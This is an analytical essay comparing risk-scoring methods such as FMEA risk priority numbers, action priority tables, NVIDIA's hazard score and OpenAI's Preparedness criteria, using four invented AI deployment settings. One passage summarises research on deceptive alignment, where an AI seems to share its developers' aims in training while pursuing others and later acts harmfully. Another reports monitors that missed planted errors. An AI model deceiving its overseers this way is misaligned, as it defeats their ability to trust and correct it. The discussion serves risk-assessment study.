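The work begins with a team drawn from several professions, which maps the process or product. For each step or part, the team lists the failure modes (what could go wrong), the causes of each and its effects. It then gives every failure three scores from 1 to 10:

- **Severity** runs from no effect to a sudden hazard.
- **Occurrence** runs from almost never to almost certain.
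- **Detection** runs the other way from what its name suggests, so a 1 means that people are almost certain to catch the failure and a 10 means that they have no known way of catching it.

Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000. The team addresses the failures with the highest RPNs first and rescores them after making changes. Better prevention lowers the occurrence score and better checks lower the detection score, but usually only a design change lowers the severity score.

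*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) reproduces a textbook example about the motor of a cooling fan. The fan may vibrate because its centre of gravity is off the axis, which scores 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. Workers may mount the motor at the wrong angle because the screw holes are symmetrical, which scores 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 and ranks first. They may also fit the motor crookedly in its housing, so that the cooling fails or the motor burns out. This is the most severe failure on the list, but it is rare and fairly easy to catch, so it scores 7 × 2 × 3 = 42 and ranks last.

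An FMEA considers one failure at a time. Barsalou notes a weakness of this method, which is that it leaves out failures caused by several events happening together. Many serious accidents are of that kind. For example, a false warning starts a nuclear war only if the people and instruments that should catch it also fail.

### Multiplying the scores

The three scores are ordinal, so their product has no clear meaning. Some users of the method now concede this. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers checks in proton therapy for cancer, describes its scores as ordinal quantities assigned by experts, not measured risks.

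The scale from 1 to 1,000 is also much coarser than it looks. Only 120 of those numbers are products of three scores, so the other 88 percent can never occur. Multiples of 11 are impossible, for instance, and the highest value below 1,000 is 900. As a result, many different failures tie. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, point out that 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores.

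Some of these ties are hard to defend. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, used the car industry's manual to look up the 15 combinations that give an RPN of 360. One is a hazardous failure that happens without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching at the design stage (10 × 9 × 4). Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but that nobody can catch at that stage (4 × 9 × 10). A manager who goes by the RPN would treat the two as equally urgent.

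The effect of adding a point to one score depends on the other two. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives an example of two failures, scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, that both come to 192. One more point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. A small disagreement about severity therefore matters most for failures that are mild, frequent and hard to notice.

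### The test settings

| Setting | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 5 | 9 | 2 | 90 |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 7 | 6 | 8 | 336 |
| C. Air-defence system | 9 | 5 | 3 | 135 |
| D. Nuclear early warning | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |

These scores are judgements, and another analyst might choose others. C gets a higher severity score than B, although B does more harm in total, because the usual severity scale reserves 9 and 10 for physical hazards. C could also be a 10 by the wording of that scale, but it gets a 9 here only so that a nuclear war can score higher. The detection scores reflect how easily people notice each failure. People notice the failures in A and C soon, but those in B and D are much harder to notice.

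D comes last although its severity score is the highest. Expected harm gives the order D, B, A, C. Judged against that order, the RPN gets two of the six pairs right (B above A and B above C), while the military matrix got none. The detection score is part of the reason B ranks first.

D scores poorly because a ten-point scale is too coarse to represent the differences between the settings, the same range compression seen in risk matrices. A failure in D does more than 600,000 times as much harm as one in C, but its severity score is only a ninth higher. D's failures are also 100,000 times rarer, and its occurrence score is a fifth of C's. The scale shrinks both differences, but it shrinks the difference in severity far more. A better severity estimate could not correct D's low score, because a failure with an occurrence score of 1 can reach at most 100, even if both other scores are 10.

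The order also depends on which numbers people assign to the grades, as with other products of ordinal scores. If the top severity grade were 12 instead of 10, D would score 12 × 1 × 8 = 96 and rank above A, which would still score 90.

The definition of the occurrence grades matters just as much. In the hospitals that Shebl and colleagues studied, a 5 meant one failure every six months. The trading agent fails once a year, so on that scale it would get at most a 4, and its RPN would be at most 40. D would then rank above it, because D's occurrence score is already the lowest possible and can't fall.

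Engineers have proposed several other ways to combine the scores, and Ciani and colleagues compared some of them on the heating and ventilation of trains. The simplest is to add the three scores, which the 2018 edition of the international standard for FMEA includes for cases where the scores are logarithmic. If each extra point means, say, ten times the frequency or ten times the harm, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Another formula raises 3 to the power of each score and adds the results, so one very high score largely determines the total. Wheeler suggests writing the scores as the digits of a code, with severity first, and sorting failures by that code. Franceschini and Galetto only compare scores, which is legitimate on ordinal scales. If all three criteria are equally important, their method gives each failure the lowest of its three scores.

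| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (RPN) | 90 | 336 | 135 | 80 | B, C, A, D |
| Sum | 16 | 21 | 17 | 19 | B, D, C, A |
| Sum of powers of 3 | 19,935 | 9,477 | 19,953 | 65,613 | D, C, A, B |
| Severity first | 5-9-2 | 7-6-8 | 9-5-3 | 10-1-8 | D, C, B, A |
| Lowest score | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | B, C, A, D |

With the same twelve scores, D ranks first under two rules, second under one and last under two. B ranges from first to last. None of the rules gives the order of expected harm, and even a rule that uses only the order of the scores, such as taking the lowest score, can rank the nuclear system last.

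Even the number of grades can change the ranking. Wheeler recommends five grades instead of ten for his code. Halving the scores and rounding up gives C, the air-defence system, the code 5-3-2 and D, the nuclear system, the code 5-1-4. C now ranks above D because grades 9 and 10 have merged, which removes the advantage that had put D ahead.

A cruder fix is to add a screening rule. Franceschini and Galetto mention a policy of examining every failure with a severity above 9 or an RPN above 500. Among the test settings, only D would qualify, on severity, since none of the four RPNs reaches 500. Franceschini and Galetto call the scheme rigid because it fixes severity as the most important criterion, but it does ensure that a catastrophic failure is examined even if its occurrence score is low.

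### Detection and speed

FMEA has no score for how quickly harm builds up. The detection score can't reliably stand in for one, because people can often stop a failure they notice early, but not always. In C, the harm takes seconds. The crew sees the missile leave and may know almost at once that something is wrong, so the system gets a detection score of 3, but nobody can call the missile back. The low score then reduces C's RPN even though the crew can't use what it knows to prevent the harm.

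Part of the problem is that "detection" has several meanings. In car design, it usually means whether tests will find a flaw before production. Shebl and colleagues describe it as how likely people are to notice a failure that has occurred, and Ciani and colleagues as the possibility of diagnosing a failure before its effects appear. If the score measured whether anyone could notice in time to prevent the harm, C would score 10. Its RPN would rise from 135 to 450, and it would rank above the benefits system.

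The car industry has dealt with this problem, but only in a supplement for systems that monitor themselves while the vehicle is in use. The supplement is part of a handbook that the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, published in 2019 with its German counterpart, the VDA. In the supplement, a monitoring score replaces the detection score. Analysts estimate the shortest time between a fault and a dangerous event. If monitoring and response take longer than that, they must score the monitoring as 10, the worst grade. The first printing defined the interval as the longest such time. AIAG (2020) corrected this to the shortest, which makes sense because a safeguard has to work even when the dangerous event comes early.

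This interval is close to the intervention window, but it starts at the fault rather than at the first detectable sign. It would give C the worst monitoring score, and A too unless an automatic limit could stop the trading within minutes. Speed acts as a cutoff here, so a response that comes an hour too late scores no worse than one that comes a second too late. A score that multiplies factors can also include speed as one of them, as NVIDIA's hazard score does.

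### The action priority table

The same handbook replaced the RPN with new tables for "action priority", according to AIAG's (2019) announcement, but kept the rest of the method. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) describes seven steps, which are planning, four analyses (of structure, functions, failures and risks), improvement and documentation. The US engineering society SAE also introduced action priority in its standard, SAE International's *J1739* (2021). Barsalou says teams following that standard may use either action priority or the RPN.

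The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the scores, it looks up their combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. At High, the team must either improve its controls or record why the present ones are good enough. At Medium it should do one or the other, and at Low it may leave the controls as they are. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and least to detection.

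It does correct some of the worst ties. Barsalou compares a life-threatening failure scored 10 × 6 × 2 with a barely noticeable one scored 2 × 6 × 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first has High priority and the second Low. Barsalou also generated 10,000 random combinations of scores. An RPN threshold of 100 would require action on 5,141 of them, while only 3,199 had High priority. Real teams do not score at random, so the difference in practice could be larger or smaller.

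The change does not raise the priority of a failure with severity 10 and occurrence 1. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page for FMEA software, reproduces the full table, which rates every combination with an occurrence score of 1 as Low, whatever the severity and detection scores. B and C are High, A is Medium, and D, the nuclear early-warning system, is Low. It ranks last again, and its owners would not be required to act.

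This row of the table makes sense for failures that cannot happen, since a team has little to gain from working on them. Barsalou explains that a low occurrence score may mean that the cause of a failure cannot arise, for example because a fixture makes it impossible to insert a part the wrong way round. But the lowest grade also covers failures with a chance of one in a million a year, and that is different from impossibility when 100 million lives are at stake.

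If the team gave D an occurrence score of 2, its priority would jump from Low to High, skipping Medium, because its detection score is 8. The treatment of the most severe setting therefore depends on whether the team scores "one in a million" as a 1 or a 2. The RPN would also rise, from 80 to 160, but that wouldn't move the setting between categories.

### Tests in hospitals

All of this assumes that the scores themselves are reasonably stable. Shebl and colleagues tested that in 2009 by asking two teams in the same English hospital trust to analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. These drugs need careful dosing and blood tests. Each team worked separately and followed the standard steps. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

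| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures identified | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes identified | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The two teams each listed about 50 failures, but two-thirds of the failures on each list were missing from the other, and the teams did not agree on the five most important. The average RPN was roughly 23 in one team and 90 in the other. A consistent difference in strictness would not change the order within either team's list, so it would not by itself explain the different priorities.

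A comparison of two teams in one trust is a small test, though the differences are large. Some later evidence suggests that individuals also disagree. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, an analysis of a cancer treatment, the highest RPN from any one rater in the first group was 320, while the highest average in that group was 207. Averaging produces a steadier list, but it can hide the score of the one expert who has seen a particular failure happen.

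Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' results with the trust's incident database for January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52 incidents involving the two drugs, of which 22 met their criteria. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database, and the other two were prescriptions for the wrong route.

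The scores did not match the records well either. The incidents were graded in the database as causing no harm or minor harm, while most of the teams' severity scores for the same failures lay between 5 and 7. One failure that the teams expected every three or four days was graded "rare" in the database. The rank correlation between the scores and the database grades was 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, and neither was statistically significant.

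This second comparison is weaker evidence against FMEA than it may appear. A correlation of 0.77 is high, and it probably failed to reach significance because there were so few cases. Incident databases are also a poor standard to judge FMEA against. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6 percent of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. Teams may therefore have been right that failures were more common than reported. The omitted doses are a more serious problem, because a team cannot score a failure it has not thought of.

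In her doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010), Shebl concluded that teams mapped the process of care reliably, but that their identification and scoring of failures was neither reliable nor valid. Shebl and colleagues suggest that hospitals could bring such a team together without scoring the failures. Wheeler, who calls any use of the RPN absurd, also thinks that going through an FMEA before production is better than doing nothing. However, the analysis takes considerable time. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours of staff time for a typical analysis in healthcare.

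### Applications to AI systems

Radiotherapy departments have applied the method to AI in the most detail. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examines the Radiation Planning Assistant, which automatically outlines the areas to treat and plans the radiation doses. Staff are supposed to check its plans before treating anyone. Earlier analyses had listed hundreds of possible failures, so the researchers asked four language models for new ones. The models proposed 190, and 79 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant suggestions and known failures.

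The experts' highest RPN was 360 (8 × 5 × 9), for staff who skip the quality checks because they assume the software has done them. The next two were for people who leave the checking to a colleague and for outlines that nobody is assigned to check. Only these three failures scored above 125, the team's threshold for high risk. Software errors made up about half of the list, but the top three failures all involved human oversight, which a ranking of settings by loss of control also needs to capture.

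The language models also scored the failures, giving them an average RPN of 110, compared with 36 from the experts. Most of the difference came from severity (7.3 against 4.1) and detection (5.4 against 2.8). Some of it is an artefact of the team keeping the higher RPN whenever several models had proposed the same failure. The gap between the two hospital teams was at least as large as this threefold gap, so the result does not show that the models are worse at scoring than people are.

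Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the ten highest-scoring failures. They found several plausible but thought their own safeguards made some unlikely, and they had not encountered most of them in practice. Nair and colleagues checked the experts' opinions against those of users, but did not compare the scores with recorded incidents. The experts agreed on each score as a group, so the study cannot show how much their individual scores would have differed.

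In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) use a version of FMEA to sort the alerts from an AI system that does audit work in several steps. They replace detection with exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads and how long its effects last, and take their four severity levels from the US military standard. They use fixed rules to decide which alerts need human review. In 220 test runs on artificial documents, 243 alerts went to human reviewers and 10,210 went to automatic tracking.

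That saves a lot of labour, but the experiment did not test whether the severity levels were right. The monitors could not tell documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. A planted error that raises no distinctive alert gets no severity level of its own, so the sorting cannot draw attention to it. Boston and colleagues used no data from systems in operation.

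Other work on AI uses the vocabulary of failure modes but doesn't test any numbers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the failures of AI agents by the scope and reversibility of the harm, the agent's autonomy, and how easily people can detect the failure in advance. It describes these ratings as illustrative. They include reversibility, which the RPN omits, but they also include detection, so multiplying them by a detection score would count detection twice.

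Touzet and colleagues analyze a failure mode closer to the worst cases of loss of control. This is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims during training but pursues others. In their example, training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the system later takes harmful actions. They rate the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but not zero, and conclude that the criticality is extreme. Ten-point scores would not support that conclusion. Severity 10 times occurrence 1 is 10 out of a possible 100, less than the 25 for a moderate failure that scores 5 on both, and its action priority would be Low.

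## NVIDIA's hazard score, which counts speed

NVIDIA, the AI chip maker, uses a score that includes a grade for how quickly harm builds up. The military matrix and the risk priority number have no such grade. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company rates the AI products it develops. The framework has applied since August 2025 and appears to be the latest version. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists it among twelve such policies from AI developers.

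NVIDIA's plans have changed more than its framework has. In 2025 Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that it was forming a coalition with other AI companies to advance open frontier models. It describes a language model released in June as "frontier-scale" on the model's page, *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026). A model can be that large without being more capable than every other, so this one may still fall outside Simkin and colleagues' definition.

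### The formula

The score applies to a single hazard, such as the risk that users will make a model produce disinformation:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Simkin and colleagues call the first bracket severity and the second observability. Each factor has three or four grades with fixed values:

| Factor | Grades and values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
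| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Detectability | Latent faults 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localized 0.5 |

As in FMEA, a hazard that is harder to detect gets a higher number. The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. The formula can produce only 36 different scores, with none between 48 and 64.

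The framework does not define its grades in numbers. It gives no annual probability at which "medium" begins and no length of time that separates "instantaneous" from "rapid". The grades are therefore ordinal, and multiplying them has the same weakness as it does in FMEA.

The meaning of "duration" is also uncertain. Simkin and colleagues recommend lowering it by returning to an earlier version of the model, withdrawing the model and practising for emergencies. These measures shorten an incident but do not repair the harm already done, which suggests that duration means the length of the incident. If so, it resembles persistence in Apollo Research's grading, and a missile that hits an airliner would be a transient hazard. But most people would probably call the result permanent, and the framework does not rule that out.

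### Consequences of the arithmetic

An instantaneous but transient hazard has a severity of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and a gradual but permanent one has a severity of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If the other factors are equal, a loss that happens in a second and is soon over therefore scores the same as one that develops over years and never ends. Simkin and colleagues give no reason for this equal weighting of speed and permanence, which results from giving both factors the same three values.

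A larger problem is that nothing in the formula depends on how many people a hazard affects or how badly it affects them. If a chatbot reveals one customer's home address to a stranger, the disclosure is immediate and nobody can take it back, so its severity is 2 + 2 = 4, the same as for a nuclear war. The word "localized" is a grade of predictability, not extent, and probably means that a failure occurs only in known places or conditions. The severity scales of the military matrix and FMEA are coarse, but they at least distinguish an injury from a death.

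The framework's only worked example has a score that its formula cannot produce. The example is a template for a model that could spread disinformation in response to adversarial prompts, and its initial hazard score is 49. The sum in each bracket can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, and no product of two such sums and a frequency from 1 to 4 is 49. The nearest possible score is 48. Multiplying 4 × 3.5 × 3.5 would give 49, but a sum of 3.5 requires a grade worth 1.5, and the table has none. The figure may be a placeholder or come from an earlier set of values.

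The template then lists three controls. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard less likely, limiting the rate of requests slows its onset, and a hidden watermark in the model's output makes it easier to detect. In the template, these controls together lower the score to 5, which the formula can produce. But starting from 48, the highest possible score below 49, improving each of the three factors by one grade would only lower the score to 18. To reach 5 without changing duration or predictability, the frequency has to fall from the highest grade to the lowest. The prompt filter would therefore have to turn a highly probable hazard into a very improbable one, and the template gives no evidence that it could.

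### The test settings

To score the four test settings, we treat each as a single hazard. Duration in the table means how long the harm lasts, because a ranking of settings should account for whether people can recover.

| Setting | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trading agent | 4 | 0.5 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 25 |
| B. Benefits-scoring system | 3 | 2 + 0.5 | 2 + 0.5 | 18.75 |
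| C. Air-defence system | 3 | 2 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 30 |
| D. Nuclear early warning | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |

A fails every year, which seems a high probability. B fails every five years and C every ten, so both are medium, and D is very low. The harm in A is mostly transient because the trading agent's owners recover nine-tenths of their loss. In the other three settings, most or all of the harm is permanent. Harm that builds within seconds or minutes counts as instantaneous here, and harm that takes three years counts as gradual.

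Detectability follows the same reasoning as in FMEA, so the failures in A and C are easy to detect and those in B and D are latent. Nobody can foresee when A, C or D will fail, so their failures count as random. B's errors come from a scoring rule that is repeatedly wrong about the same kinds of claimant, so "localized" fits them best.

The resulting order is C, A, B, D, the reverse of the order by expected harm, so the formula gets all six pairs wrong. If only lasting harm counts, it gets one pair right, because C does more lasting harm a year than A. The complete reversal is partly an accident of the invented figures, but D comes last because the formula gives a hazard with a frequency of 1 a score of at most 16. D already has that maximum, and would still have it if the war killed one person instead of 100 million.

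The order also depends on details that the framework leaves open or does not explain:

| Version | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored above | 25 | 18.75 | 30 | 16 | C, A, B, D |
| Harm within minutes is "rapid" | 15 | 18.75 | 30 | 12 | C, B, A, D |
| Duration refers to the incident | 25 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 10 | A, B and C tied, D |
| Factors in brackets multiplied | 4 | 3 | 12 | 16 | D, C, A, B |

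The third version treats the incidents in C and D as transient, while B keeps its score because its errors continue until somebody corrects them. The trading agent then ranks above the air-defence battery. The fourth version uses the original grades and only replaces the two plus signs with multiplication signs. The maximum is still 64, since 2 × 2 equals 2 + 2, but the nuclear system moves from last place to first. Simkin and colleagues do not explain why they add the factors inside the brackets and multiply everything else.

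Addition also has an odd effect on how much the score falls when a hazard is slowed down. Simkin and colleagues recommend keeping a human involved in all decisions in high-stakes contexts, because this slows automated actions and leaves time to intervene. If such measures made the onset gradual instead of instantaneous, the trading agent's score (A) would fall by 15, from 25 to 10, and the battery's (C) by 11.25, from 30 to 18.75. Slowing the trading agent therefore lowers the score more, even though its owners recover most of their money anyway and the battery's victims die. Time to intervene should matter more when nobody can repair the harm.

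A control that reduces only the size of the harm does not lower the score. If a limit on the trading agent's positions cut its worst loss from $500 million to $5 million, A's score would stay at 25.

### The preliminary rating

Before scoring any hazards, NVIDIA gives the whole product a model risk (MR) rating from 1 to 5. It rates the intended use, the capabilities and the level of autonomy separately, and the highest of the three becomes the rating. The table gives the main examples for each level:

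| Rating | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, recommendations, translation | Model that answers requests through an interface |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, visual reasoning, image or speech synthesis | Deterministic agent |
| MR3 | Health care, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
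| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| MR5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

The first column ranks settings, with defence above transport and health care, and finance below them. Simkin and colleagues give the example of an object-recognition model, which is fairly low-risk when it monitors stock in a shop under human supervision but riskier when it identifies surgical instruments, because its mistakes could injure a patient. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and give less systematic attention to where and how people deploy it. NVIDIA's rating is at least a partial exception, since it takes the setting into account.

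The rating determines how much oversight a product gets. At MR5, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment, which includes the hazard scores. At MR4, the head of the business unit must approve it. At MR3, engineers document their tests and safeguards and review them periodically. Below MR3, they only document the test results. A product that moves from transport to defence would rise from MR3 to MR4 and need approval from the head of the business unit before release.

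Ordinary safeguards do not lower the rating. The vision system of an automated vehicle stays at MR3 even if its perception is perfect and it has backups. A company can lower the rating only by narrowing the system's use. For example, it could bring an MR5 model down to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically preventing it from running under any others.

Test settings A and C are MR5 because they act without anyone's approval. Finance alone would have given A only MR2. D is at least MR4 because it is a defence system, although it only advises. B is harder to place because the list of uses does not mention welfare or any other public administration. If B applies a fixed formula, it is probably a deterministic agent and therefore MR2. D, the nuclear system, now ranks well above B, the benefits office, because the preliminary rating ignores likelihood, so D's rarity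 no longer lowers its rank.

In NVIDIA's hazard score, a low frequency can offset permanent and immediate harm, whereas the preliminary rating is the highest of three ratings, so the other two can't lower it. Taking the highest rating is also safer on ordinal scales, since it requires only that MR3 mean roughly the same level of risk in each column.

The disadvantage is that the preliminary rating depends only on the highest rating, so it hardly distinguishes between settings for general-purpose models with many undefined capabilities. Such a model is MR5 in both a toy shop and a missile battery, unless its developer restricts it.

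The two rules also apply in sequence, so a setting's hazards can go unnoticed. Only MR4 and MR5 products require a completed detailed assessment. If B is MR2, its owners might never have to calculate a hazard score, so nobody would record that its errors are latent and its harm mostly permanent.

### Relative scores

Simkin and colleagues intend their scores for comparing risks across models and types of risk, not as exact measurements. They argue that such comparisons are far more valuable because people perceive risks differently, so the exact size of any one risk provides little insight. A common scale is meant to help engineers weigh trade-offs, for instance when a safeguard reduces one risk but increases another. They admit that the preliminary rating has known reliability problems, but consider its criteria a better proxy for risk than the amount of computing power used in training.

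This is a reasonable argument for comparing a hazard before and after a control, because the number of people exposed will often stay the same. It is less convincing for comparing different hazards. A relative score has to put risks in the right order, even if it doesn't give the right size for each, and it is unlikely to do so when it leaves out how much harm each one does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still lists keeping risk measures comparable as an unsolved problem.

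Hazard scores are also hard to turn into a ranking of settings, because a real setting has many hazards. Teams using the framework are meant to categorise the cumulative risk of these hazards, but it has no rule for adding up the scores, so it is unclear whether ten hazards that score 3 are as serious as one that scores 30. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, treat the risk of an AI agent as a composition of the risks of its components, with allowance for faults that grow as they spread from one component to the next. They also define risk differently, as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm, given the context and the controls, with no separate terms for speed or observability.

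### SaferAI's evaluation

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, has compared the framework with those of eleven other developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | NVIDIA | Median of the twelve | Highest |
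|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

NVIDIA shares eighth place with xAI, and Cohere has the lowest overall score, 8 percent. The overall score weights the four dimensions equally, so NVIDIA's better result in governance partly offsets its tenth place in risk analysis.

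Stelling and colleagues call the hazard formula sophisticated and commend NVIDIA for dividing severity into parts and adding observability. Partly for these features, they gave the framework 50 percent for prioritising severe and probable risks. They gave it zero for a precisely defined method, because it does not explain how to grade duration, detectability or any other factor. They also object that NVIDIA does not explain the fall from 49 to 5 in the template or why a remaining risk of 5 would be acceptable. None of the twelve developers publishes probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios.

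The exact percentages deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks say, not how well the processes they describe work, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly. Their summary of NVIDIA lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths and a lack of risk modelling among its weaknesses, which suggests that some of the scoring is noisy. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, which came third. The two-point gap between NVIDIA and the median therefore means little, but readers can easily check the specific objections to NVIDIA's formula against the text of its framework.

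NVIDIA scored only 3 percent for setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that it could easily add one by naming a score that the remaining risk must stay below. But such a limit would be dangerous with the present formula. A limit of 20 would reject the trading agent and the air-defence system but accept the benefits system and the nuclear early-warning system. D has the lowest score of the four, so any limit that accepted any of them would accept D. Stelling and colleagues would prefer a tolerance that states the chance of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage, which would require NVIDIA to estimate the size of the harm.

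## OpenAI's five criteria for the gravest risks

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses five criteria to choose which risks it watches most closely. They appear in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). A risk has to meet all five, so doing well on one can't make up for failing another.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm |
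| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

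OpenAI wrote these criteria for capabilities, meaning what a model can do or help someone do, not for settings. A capability whose risk meets all five becomes a Tracked Category. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well.

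None of the five criteria concerns likelihood. A chain of causes can be plausible in OpenAI's sense and still be very improbable. OpenAI considers likelihood only later, when it decides whether the safeguards for a particular deployment "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase it does not quantify. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about how sure OpenAI has to be, and that the document is therefore not much of a commitment.

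### The severity floor

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. A risk can meet the bar through either casualties or financial damage, which implies an exchange rate between the two. If "thousands" of casualties means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means 200 billion, one casualty is equivalent to 100 million dollars. That is ten times the rate in the harm unit and a thousand times the rate implied by the scale in Saeri and colleagues' survey. Measured in harm units, a purely financial disaster therefore has to be ten times as large as a lethal one to meet the bar.

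The definition sets no time period and doesn't specify whether harm from separate incidents is added together. If it is, even a recurring moderate failure will eventually reach the floor. The benefits system in B does 4 billion dollars of damage every five years on average, so it would take about 250 years to reach 200 billion.

### The fifth criterion

An outcome meets the fifth criterion if its severe harms are "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". An explosion in a city would meet the first condition. The release of a contagious pathogen might meet only the second, since most of the deaths would come weeks later, when nobody could prevent them any more.

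A hazard can therefore meet OpenAI's criterion through either speed or permanence. NVIDIA's score adds the two, so a hazard with both rates higher than a hazard with only one. Both hazards meet OpenAI's criterion, so nobody has to weigh warning time against ease of repair.

The drawback is that a fast harm passes even if people can repair nearly all of it. Suppose a trading agent a thousand times larger than the one in A lost 500 billion dollars within minutes, and its owners recovered 450 billion. The initial loss is immediate and above the severity floor, so it meets both criteria. The lasting loss of 50 billion is below the floor, but OpenAI doesn't say whether to subtract recovered money.

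The word "remediate" is also ambiguous. A benefits system a hundred times larger than B would do 40,000 harm units of damage over three years, or 400 billion dollars. An auditor could stop it at any point, but three-quarters of the damage could not be repaired, so the system meets the criterion if remediating means repairing the harm afterwards, but not if it means stopping the harm. The word "inevitable" suggests that it means stopping the harm, since "inevitable" normally describes something that hasn't happened yet. In that case the criterion has more to do with the intervention window than with reversibility, and the answer for B would depend on whether anyone notices the errors in time.

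### Meta's version

OpenAI credits an earlier framework from Meta as a source for its criteria. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but an outcome is plausible only if Meta can define a scenario that it can simulate, which is nearly the same requirement. "Catastrophic" has no numerical threshold. It requires devastating, large-scale effects that may be irreversible, so permanence is part of two of the four criteria.

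Meta says the last criterion is meant to exclude catastrophic harms that "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", which it handles through other safety processes. This explanation is looser than the criterion itself, because a gradual harm with no remedy would still meet it, as would an immediate harm that people could partly repair.

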